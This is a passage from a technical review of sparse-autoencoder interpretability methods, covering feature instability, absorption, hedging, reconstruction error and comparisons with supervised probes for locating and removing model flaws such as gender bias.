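Each $u$ has length 1, and all three are at right angles to one another. The cosine between any $e$ and any $u$ is $\tfrac23$ or $-\tfrac13$. No pair reaches the usual matching threshold of 0.7, so the two dictionaries count as having no features in common, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

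Let $e_1$ be the flaw, and let $e_2$ and $e_3$ be concepts the model needs. The table gives the readout of each after projecting out different directions.

| Directions removed | Flaw ($e_1$) | Concept $e_2$ | Concept $e_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $u_1$ | 5/9 | 5/9 | 8/9 |
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator using the first dictionary can remove the flaw and nothing else, but one using the second can remove it completely only by removing all three directions, which also destroys the two useful concepts. The two investigators would agree on the subspace that contains the flaw but not on any feature within it.

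The sparsity penalty is supposed to prevent this. If $e_1$ usually occurs alone, the first dictionary represents it with one activation of 1. The second needs $u_1$ and $u_2$ at $\tfrac23$ each, which raises the penalty to $\tfrac43$ and still leaves an error because activations can't be negative. Training would then favour the first dictionary. The ambiguity is serious when the data fill the space so that no set of directions is clearly the sparsest.

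Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of one dictionary spanned nearly the same space as those of another, even though the individual directions differed. They also built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight features active at a time. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Dictionaries with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the dictionaries recovered the plane itself reasonably well.

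This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but the team does not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. The reproducible space in GPT-2 is also very large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions use, was 59–65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. For stable features, it was about 80%. Projecting out hundreds of dimensions to remove one flaw would wreck the model, so the finding is more useful for explaining the instability than for repairing the model.

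A feature that does reappear might also be a false match, since in a region crowded with directions it could pass the threshold by matching a neighbour that means something else. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when features are active. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. So the stable features in their dictionaries seem to be the same, at least in what they respond to. It would take an ablation experiment to establish whether they also have the same effect on the model's output.

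They also showed that an investigator with just one dictionary can estimate which features are stable. They combined six easily computed statistics into a score, including how often a feature is active and how close its ten nearest neighbours are. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the score ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency alone. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor, at 82%, and features with closer neighbours tended to be more stable, contrary to what the team expected. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M did worse than chance when applied directly to GPT-2, at 41%, but reached 77% after the team rescaled the statistics.

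### Training more stable dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and measure it routinely. Their measure, like several others, is the average similarity after one-to-one matching. Such averages are easy to misread. In the example with three axes, the best matching has an average cosine of $\tfrac23$, although no feature has a match at 0.7.

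Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured an average stability of about 0.5 for TopK dictionaries on DINOv2, an image model. Their fix requires every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of recorded activation vectors, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Because the data are the same in every run, this limits how much the directions can vary between runs. A relaxed version allows small departures from the averages. They report stability comparable to that of older, more stable methods, with no loss of reconstruction quality. However, their evidence comes from image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions when they tried archetypal dictionaries on text.

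Another approach is to give the features a fixed order. Matryoshka dictionaries do this loosely, because features within each nested group can still trade places. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, make every feature the end of its own group, so that training puts the most useful features first. They prove that the best ordered dictionary is unique under certain conditions. One is that, if $m$ features are active at once, any $2m$ feature directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be built from the others. Features crowded into a plane violate this condition, because any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the situation that Gerasimov and colleagues simulated.

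On artificial data, ordered dictionaries were more similar to each other than ordinary ones were (0.66 compared with 0.57) and much closer to the true directions (0.81 compared with 0.48). The ordinary dictionaries were more similar to each other than to the true directions, so dictionaries trained from two seeds can share the same wrong features. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered dictionaries were more stable than Matryoshka ones for the leading features but less stable over all 4,096. They would therefore suit a search for a broad concept among the leading features better than a search for a rare flaw.

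Matryoshka dictionaries do not solve the problem by themselves. On the same artificial data, they were slightly less stable than ordinary ones. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) repeatedly trained a Matryoshka dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, each time keeping the features that mattered most for predicting the next token. After seven cycles they had a core of 197 out of about 65,000 features. But they copied the encoder directions of the chosen features into each new run and froze them. The core therefore shows that those features remained useful, which is a weaker result than several independent runs finding them.

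Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed vectors about as well as an ordinary dictionary and scored 0.258 on SCR with 20 ablated features, compared with 0.269 for the ordinary one. Judging by Chanin's audit, that gap is small enough to be noise. Pooling seems to make features more stable without making repairs much worse, but it doesn't make repairs work better, and it requires training several dictionaries first. It would also discard an unstable feature even if no other feature captured a particular flaw.

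Penalising large weights also helps. With such a penalty, Jedryszek and Crook raised the strictly shared portion of active features from under 2% to about 35%. The steering success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived in that test, and the team suspects that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. They did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size to check.

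More stable dictionaries often perform worse in other ways. In the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU dictionaries had far fewer unstable features than TopK dictionaries at similar sparsity (0.3% against 9.8%) but explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). ReLU dictionaries were also the worst at removing spurious cues in SAEBench. JumpReLU dictionaries came closest to a good compromise, with 3.4% of features unstable and 88% of the variance explained.

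### Useful but not unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary widths and choose the one that suits the task. On this view, a flaw may be located in more than one set of features. If ablating a set of features removes gender bias from a classifier and leaves its accuracy intact, the repair has worked, even if another dictionary would have produced a different set.

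This is a good reply when someone can measure the result. In SHIFT, one can do so by checking the repaired classifier on people from all four groups. But a dictionary that is useful with one seed may be less useful with another, as the SCR scores in Chanin's audit suggest. An investigator whose repair fails should therefore try a second dictionary before concluding that features can't locate the flaw.

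Whether a second dictionary finds the same feature matters more when the feature is meant to explain the flaw. "The model misbehaves because of a toxic persona" is a claim about the model, so it would be weaker if a second dictionary split the same activity into sarcasm, villainy and bad advice. Researchers found similar persona features in Llama and Qwen with separately trained dictionaries, which suggests that the concept recurs, but this doesn't show that another dictionary for GPT-4o would contain the same direction.

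A subspace may be a better target than any list of features for blocking a flaw during fine-tuning. Principal components depend only on the recorded vectors, not on a random seed, and blocking them reduced emergent misalignment more than blocking features did. A person still has to decide what each component represents.

The reply is weakest when a search finds nothing. If a dictionary has no feature for deceiving users, it isn't safe to conclude that the model lacks the concept, because about 35% of features appear in only one of nine dictionaries, and small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain.

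## What a dictionary misses or mislabels

A dictionary can mislead even when it has a feature for the flaw. An investigator might find a feature whose strongest examples are all about women, name it "gender" and ablate it. Other features or the error term may still carry information about gender to the classifier. The ablation may also remove part of the signal for profession, or the name may be wrong.

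### Absorption

A general feature sometimes fails to fire on inputs where a more specific feature fires. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this while studying how Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word. They trained a probe for each letter, then looked for the feature closest to each probe. In a layer-3 dictionary of about 16,000 features, one feature detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell.

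A feature that responds only to variants of "short" fires there instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the vector. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature did. Once the team had removed the probe's direction from this feature, ablating what remained of it had no significant effect, so its effect on the answer came from the first-letter information it had absorbed.

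The sparsity penalty rewards this. To see why in terms of biographies, let $g$ be the direction for "woman" and $q$ the direction for "midwife", at right angles, and suppose that every midwife in the dictionary's training text is a woman. The proof by Chanin and colleagues covers a family of dictionaries with a setting $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Woman" feature | $\mathrm{ReLU}((g-\delta q)\cdot x)$ | $g$ |
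| "Midwife" feature | $\mathrm{ReLU}(q\cdot x)$ | $q+\delta g$ |

For a woman who is not a midwife, $x=g$, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. For a midwife, $x=g+q$, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g+(q+\delta g)=g+q$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, but the activations add up to $2-\delta$, so the penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the "woman" feature never fires on midwives. (The proof lets the second direction grow longer than 1. If its length stays at 1, the total still falls, from 2 to $\sqrt2$.)

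Ablating the "woman" feature in this dictionary removes nothing from the vector for a midwife's biography, because the feature doesn't activate there. All of the gender information stays in the vector as part of the "midwife" feature, which anyone would keep as relevant to nursing. Projecting out $g$ would work better here, because absorption leaves the general feature's direction correct and makes only its activation wrong. The projection would still weaken any concepts that overlap with $g$.

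The specific concept need not always imply the general one. In one simulation, the specific concept appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5%. The general feature's activation was 1.00 when its concept appeared alone and 0.67 when both were present, so ablating the feature when both were present would leave about a third of the general concept behind. The same pattern appeared with a BatchTopK dictionary, which has no L1 penalty.

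To measure absorption in real dictionaries, the team took words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fired. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and a direction at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. It rose with the dictionary's width and sparsity and varied widely between letters. Every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, showed some absorption. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it excludes cases where several features share the absorbed concept or the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because the model has by then moved the information about the letter to another token, and ablating anything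 at the original word has little effect.

The team also tried to change the model's answer by zeroing the feature for the true letter and activating the feature for another. With the best dictionaries this worked well on average, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. An investigator who looks only at average accuracy after an ablation could easily miss this difference.

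### Hedging

Making the dictionary narrower reduces absorption but causes another problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they studied dictionaries that have fewer features than the model has concepts. If two concepts are correlated and only one has a feature, training mixes some of the other concept into that feature because this lowers the average reconstruction error.

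In the smallest case, two concepts are at right angles and the dictionary has a single feature. The second concept appears only together with the first. The best single direction is then a mixture of the two. Raising the sparsity penalty does not correct this, because adding the second concept never makes the feature fire more often.

Here is an illustration with gender and profession, using the frequencies from one of their examples. In the dictionary's training text, 30% of inputs contain "woman" alone, 10% contain "woman" and "nurse", and the rest contain neither. If the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1 and there are no offsets, the direction with the lowest reconstruction error is about

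$$d=0.96\,g_{\text{woman}}+0.29\,g_{\text{nurse}}$$

This feature would look like a gender feature because it fires on every woman and only on women. The table shows the readouts before and after an investigator ablates it, including those for a male nurse, an example that does not appear in the training text.

| Biography | "Woman" before | "Woman" after | "Nurse" before | "Nurse" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
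| Woman, not a nurse | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Woman, nurse | 1 | −0.19 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Man, nurse | 0 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.92 |

The ablation removes over a third of the "nurse" signal from the female nurse but only 8% from the male nurse. A classifier that relies on that signal would be less likely to recognise a woman as a nurse, so the repair has reversed the bias. Projecting out $d$ would have exactly the same effect, because the direction is wrong here.

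A strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing when the concepts were merely correlated. But when the concepts tended not to occur together, the feature contained a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

To detect hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training it, alongside a copy without the additions. If an old feature had been hedging, its direction should lose part of what the new features now represent. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted what random directions would give. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but it did not disappear at any width up to 65,536. In one case they added a single feature, which came to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old feature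 that changed most in that direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets.

Any choice of width is therefore a compromise, because narrow dictionaries show more hedging and wide ones more absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries use nested groups to discourage absorption, but each inner group is in effect a very narrow dictionary, so it is prone to hedging. The team improved several benchmark scores by reducing the weight of the inner groups in the loss. However, the best weighting differed between SCR and TPP, and Chanin's later audit gives reasons to distrust both metrics.

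To check for hedging, one can measure how the ablation affected the concept one wanted to keep, separately for female nurses, male nurses, female professors and male professors. An overall accuracy figure could hide the damage shown in the table. But this check needs labelled examples from all four groups, and SHIFT was designed for cases where nobody has them.

### Features that miss their own kind of text

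People usually name a feature by reading texts on which it fires. These can show that it fires on texts about women, for example, but not that it fires on all such texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature fires on new text of the same kind. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate it, mostly those that activate it most strongly, and had the model write ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new passages on which it fires. The prompt didn't describe the feature, so a poor description could not lower the score.

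In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma-2-2B, most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 (about 2%) had 0.2 or less. Average sensitivity fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. All seven types of dictionary tested, including Matryoshka, showed this decline.

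A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, human judges compared 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a highly interpretable feature with real examples for that feature. The judges didn't know where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the failures as indistinguishable from the real examples, versus 83% of passages that did activate the feature. One judge was an author, but the blinding makes bias unlikely.

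If the "gender" feature has a sensitivity of 0.5, it fails to activate on half of the texts that resemble those that activate it most strongly, so ablating it does nothing on that half. Absorption is one possible reason, but the score includes misses from any cause.

The averages probably overstate the dictionaries' quality, because the team had to exclude features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that stopped firing when the team shortened the passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries and 51% in the 65,000-feature ones. Features for rare or context-dependent flaws are likely to be among those excluded.

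A high sensitivity score can also mislead, because the test uses new passages modeled on the feature's own examples and doesn't check the name someone gave it. If a feature fires only on "she" and "her", GPT-4.1-mini will write more passages with those words, and the feature will pass. The investigator who named it "gender" will not learn that it doesn't fire on "née", women's first names or "fraternity".

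### What is in the error term

SHIFT leaves everything in the error term in place. This would matter little if the error were only noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined what the error term contains for published dictionaries on two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B.

They found that the error vector has a lot of structure. A fixed linear map applied to the original vector $x$ predicted about half of the error's variance, ranging from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. A linear map also predicted 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The team thinks there are whole subspaces the dictionaries mostly fail to learn. If gender lies partly in such a subspace, a linear classifier can detect it there as easily as anywhere else.

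The nonlinear remainder seems different. If it were a sum of concepts the dictionary had not learned, its length should be easy to predict from $x$, but it was harder to predict than the length of the linear part. A new dictionary trained on the remainder also reconstructed it less well, and gave less interpretable features, than one trained on the linear part. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size as dictionaries got wider, and a more powerful encoder hardly reduced it. Larger dictionaries also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. If a dictionary reconstructs a biography poorly, a wider one probably won't help much.

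Both parts of the error affect the model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues replaced the vector with its reconstruction, which makes the model worse at predicting the next token, and then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, so the error term can't simply be deleted.

Dictionaries are most likely to miss rare concepts. In a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, where concept frequencies varied as they do in real text, almost all the concepts that dictionaries recovered were among the most frequent. TopK dictionaries did best, recovering 43% of the 3,200 concepts. Training a dictionary further on relevant text, as Muhamed and colleagues did, helps with rare concepts but probably not with the nonlinear part of what dictionaries miss.

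One can estimate how much of the cue lies outside the features. If $p$ is the weight vector of a gender probe trained on the original vectors, its score splits exactly into parts:

$$p\cdot x=p\cdot b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,(p\cdot d_i)+p\cdot\varepsilon(x)$$

If the last term is higher on average for women than for men, part of the gender signal is in the error term, and no choice of features will remove that part. This test checks only one direction, so a classifier retrained after the ablation could still detect gender along another.

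### Concepts that need more than one direction

Every method described so far assumes that a concept is a single direction, present to some degree. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports exceptions. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and recorded the vectors at the name of the day. The days formed a circle in the two directions along which the vectors varied most, and so did the months in a similar task. The paper presents evidence that the models use these circles to compute the answer. GPT-2 also has circles but cannot do the task.

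The interpretation is still in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekdays using nearly 50,000 excerpts from web text. Some vectors appear to lie on the circle between two days, either because they have moved around it or because the surrounding text has shifted them. To separate these explanations, the paper puts all seven days after the same text and subtracts their average. Under either interpretation, the weekdays occupy a subspace with more than one dimension.

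If the days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle, projecting out Monday's direction would erase Monday but only shorten Tuesday's vector from length 1 to 0.78. Gender could cause a similar problem. Suppose a model has three directions in one plane, for a woman, a man and a person of unstated gender. Ablating the "woman" feature moves women to the centre of the plane but leaves men where they were, so a classifier can still separate the two groups. Removing the whole plane would prevent this, but would also remove anything else the model represents there.

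### Testing for a surviving cue

Absorption, low sensitivity, the error term and extra dimensions all leave gender information in the vector after the ablation. The most thorough way to look for it is to train a new gender probe on the ablated vectors. The probe has to be new because an old one depends on directions that the ablation may have removed. If the new probe does no better than chance, a linear classifier can no longer recover gender at that layer.

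The data for this probe must be balanced, because in the biased training set a probe could predict gender perfectly from profession alone. A linear probe is also weak evidence of what the later layers of a language model can extract, since those layers are not linear. A probe can also raise a false alarm by finding information that the classifier never uses.

Counterfactual inputs avoid the false alarm. The investigator takes biographies that were not used to choose the features, changes "she" to "he" along with the names and titles, and runs both versions with the ablation in place. If the classifier's answer differs, it still responds to something in the edit. This test needs no profession labels, but it covers only the words someone thought to change. "Midwife" would probably not be among them, and changing it would also change the profession. For a flaw such as a misaligned persona, nobody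 has a list of words to swap.

The two checks work better together. The probe can find texts that it confidently classifies as being about women even though the "gender" feature is at zero, the same method the absorption study used to find "short". Those are the texts to use for building counterfactuals.

### Plausible labels from random networks

A clear label is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, and others had random embeddings too. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, and each description was scored on how well it predicted where the feature fires.

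In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. As a control, the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, which destroys any consistent link between words and vectors, and the score fell to near chance. So the descriptions capture something real, but much of it seems to be in the text. Any given word is usually absent, and a random network may largely preserve that sparsity.

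The gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest sizes, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. The objection is therefore weakest for Pythia-70M, the model in the original biographies experiment.

Heap and colleagues did find that features in the random models tended to fire on one token or a few at every layer, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A dictionary for a network that has learned nothing could therefore contain a feature for "she" but probably not one for sarcasm.

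An investigator can check a "gender" feature by training a second dictionary on a randomised copy of the model and looking for a similar feature. If there is one, the label is evidence only that the text contains gendered words, not that the model learned anything about gender in training. The trained model may still use the feature, though. The classifier of professors and nurses relied on features for single words, and ablating them helped. The random network can't be used to test this, because it has no useful behaviour to change.

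Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained everything else. In another they fixed the encoder instead. In a third they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. They scored 0.73 on RAVEL, the editing test that had looked like a promising replacement for SCR, compared with 0.72 for fully trained dictionaries.

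The dictionary in the third version could still learn a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Random directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions almost never come that close to a given concept. But by the calculation in the previous section, projecting out a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to the flaw would leave 64% of the flaw. A dictionary whose features point that far from the model's concepts can evidently score as well as a normal one, so the scores are a poor guide to whether an ablation will be complete.

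## Features compared with probes and other supervised directions

A gender probe can check how much gender information remains after an ablation, but it could also replace the sparse autoencoder's features. The probe's weights are a direction in the model's activation space, and anyone with labelled examples can compute them without training a sparse autoencoder. If such directions work as well as features, there is little reason to search the features for a flaw.

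### Fitting a direction to labels

Three common methods all start from activation vectors recorded at one place in the model, with each vector labeled for whether the concept is present.

The simplest supervised direction is the difference of means, $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, where $\mu_1$ is the average activation vector for examples with the concept and $\mu_0$ is the average for examples without it. A linear probe learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that, for an activation vector $x$, $w\cdot x+b$ is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent.

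LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, returns an edit to the vectors. It looks for the smallest average change after which no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) needs labels to fit this edit but not to apply it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the general formula, which for a concept with two values reduces to

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

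where $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. LEACE measures the concept along $w$ but subtracts it along $\delta$, much as a sparse autoencoder reads with its encoder and writes with its decoder.

An example shows why a probe's direction can differ from the difference of means. Suppose a concept of strength $c$ adds $c\,(1,0)$ to the vector, and something unrelated, of strength $n$, adds $n\,(1,1)$. The ideal probe direction is $(1,-1)$, because its dot product with the vector is $c$ whatever $n$ is. The difference of means points along $(1,0)$.

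| Change to the vector | What remains of the concept | What remains of the other signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $c\,(1,0)$ | $n\,(1,1)$ |
| Project out the probe's direction | $c\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $n\,(1,1)$ |
| Project out the difference of means | nothing | $n\,(0,1)$ |
| LEACE | a constant | $n\,(1,1)$ |

The probe detects the concept perfectly, but projecting out its direction leaves much of the concept behind. Steering with that direction is also imprecise, because adding $(1,-1)$ lowers $n$ by 1 as well as raising $c$ by 2.

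LEACE does best here, but its guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the dataset as a whole. Men and women could have the same average vector overall but different averages among nurses, provided the averages differ in the opposite direction among professors.

These methods avoid the problem of unstable dictionaries, since the same labelled vectors always give the same difference of means and the same LEACE edit. But the labels have to separate the concept from everything else. Suppose a biography is represented by two numbers, the first 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, the second 1 for a nurse and 0 for a professor. On a balanced set, the difference of means between women and men is $(1,0)$. On the biased training set of Marks and colleagues, where every woman is a nurse and every man a professor, the difference is $(1,1)$. Projecting out this direction sends both the female nurse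 and the male professor to $(0,0)$, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

### 113 classification tasks

Features might still have an advantage when labels are few or unreliable. A probe on a handful of meaningful features should have less opportunity to fit chance patterns in a small dataset than a probe on thousands of coordinates. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page.

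They recorded the vector at the last token of each text in Gemma-2-9B. For the feature probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted a logistic regression to those features alone. The competing methods, which included ordinary logistic regression and small neural networks, used the vector itself. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

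The team didn't simply ask which method won. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, and asked whether adding feature probes to the options improved the result on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. (An extra option can hurt if it looks best on the validation data and then does worse on the test.)

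Feature probes brought no meaningful average gain under harder conditions either, when the team cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The team also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupts the validation data too, they compared one feature probe directly with logistic regression and found no advantage.

On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, feature probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it hardly responded to the French phrase. Ablating that feature to repair a flaw would therefore have little effect on French text.

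An earlier report from Anthropic found a slight advantage for features when a probe used every token instead of just the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar effect when they took each feature's maximum over the text, which raised the share of tasks that feature probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the competing methods also had a sensible way to combine tokens. The team describes this as part of a pattern in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, where they say that promising results for sparse autoencoders kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline.

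### Harmful requests and Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a task more relevant to safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. They also included innocent requests that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capital letters.

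An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on new data. No single feature matched it, even on the training data. Probes on several features did almost perfectly on familiar data but transferred less well to the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had failed to capture some useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original vectors, AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the new data. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information that made the ordinary probe robust.

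The ordinary probe already scored 0.999, so features could at best have matched it, which made this a poor task for finding an advantage. Marks, whose group devised SHIFT, objected to the test in a comment on the post. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes, because it isn't obvious that a classifier generalises better just because it depends on few concepts. He would consider it fairer to have a person read the features and decide which ones the probe may use. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and write that they are now less sure that even an ideal dictionary should give better probes.

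The team nonetheless gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. They say the probing results alone would not have persuaded them, and that they also weighed other negative results appearing at the time, known defects such as absorption and missing features, and the shortage of clear successes against good baselines. They kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if its main problems became tractable. Others have continued this research. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new sparse-autoencoder variant that averages over turns of a conversation.

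### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as concept detection, using 500 concepts and two layers in each of two Gemma models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote examples that contained it, and the team used 144 labelled examples for training. Another language model scored steering by giving each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

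| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature, chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means but steered much worse, and worse than features did. One would expect this from the example with $(1,-1)$. A probe that detects harmful intent almost perfectly may therefore be a poor choice for removing it.

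Features did badly at detection mainly because of their descriptions. The 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of the features, so a feature with a wrong description was tested on a concept it doesn't represent. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised detection to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The detection test was also fairly easy, since just counting the words in a text reached 0.914.

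Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching their activity with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to the published result for LoRA and far above the published result for features, but below prompting.

This shows that some features steer well and that the published descriptions made them look worse than they are. The comparison with LoRA is less secure, because LoRA was scored on other concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so those labels were probably easier. Keeping only the best matches leaves out every concept that has no good feature, but someone repairing a model can't choose a flaw that the dictionary covers well. The method also needs labelled text, so it loses the advantage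 sparse autoencoders have of working without labels.

None of these experiments removed a concept to repair a model. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, which aims to make a model lose certain knowledge. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Farrell and others in which suppressing features removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than other methods. They also cite one case in which ablating features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labels were scarce.

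### Concepts nobody suspected

Peng, Movva and colleagues accept most of these results but think they concern the wrong kind of task. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), they point out that the experimenter always supplied the concept, as in detecting basketball players or making the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. A supervised method should do better at such tasks, because the dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the original vector and companies train chat models to follow prompts.

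A supervised method needs someone to name a concept first. A dictionary can supply a list of candidate concepts that includes some the researcher didn't expect and is still short enough for a computer to rank. Errors in the features also matter less in this use, because a researcher can check what a feature suggests without relying on the feature itself. For example, if a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines directly and test this. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if nobody knew it was the answer, even if the concept itself was familiar.

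Their best evidence comes from work led by Movva, one of the paper's authors. His team trained a dictionary on vectors for whole texts, selected the features that best predicted an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful. The same method, applied to people's ratings of chatbot answers, showed that they often preferred toxic ones. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn the same preference, so the dictionary helped find a flaw before it reached a model.

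While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They hadn't suspected this flaw, and doubt they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. They then corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe that later outperformed the features.

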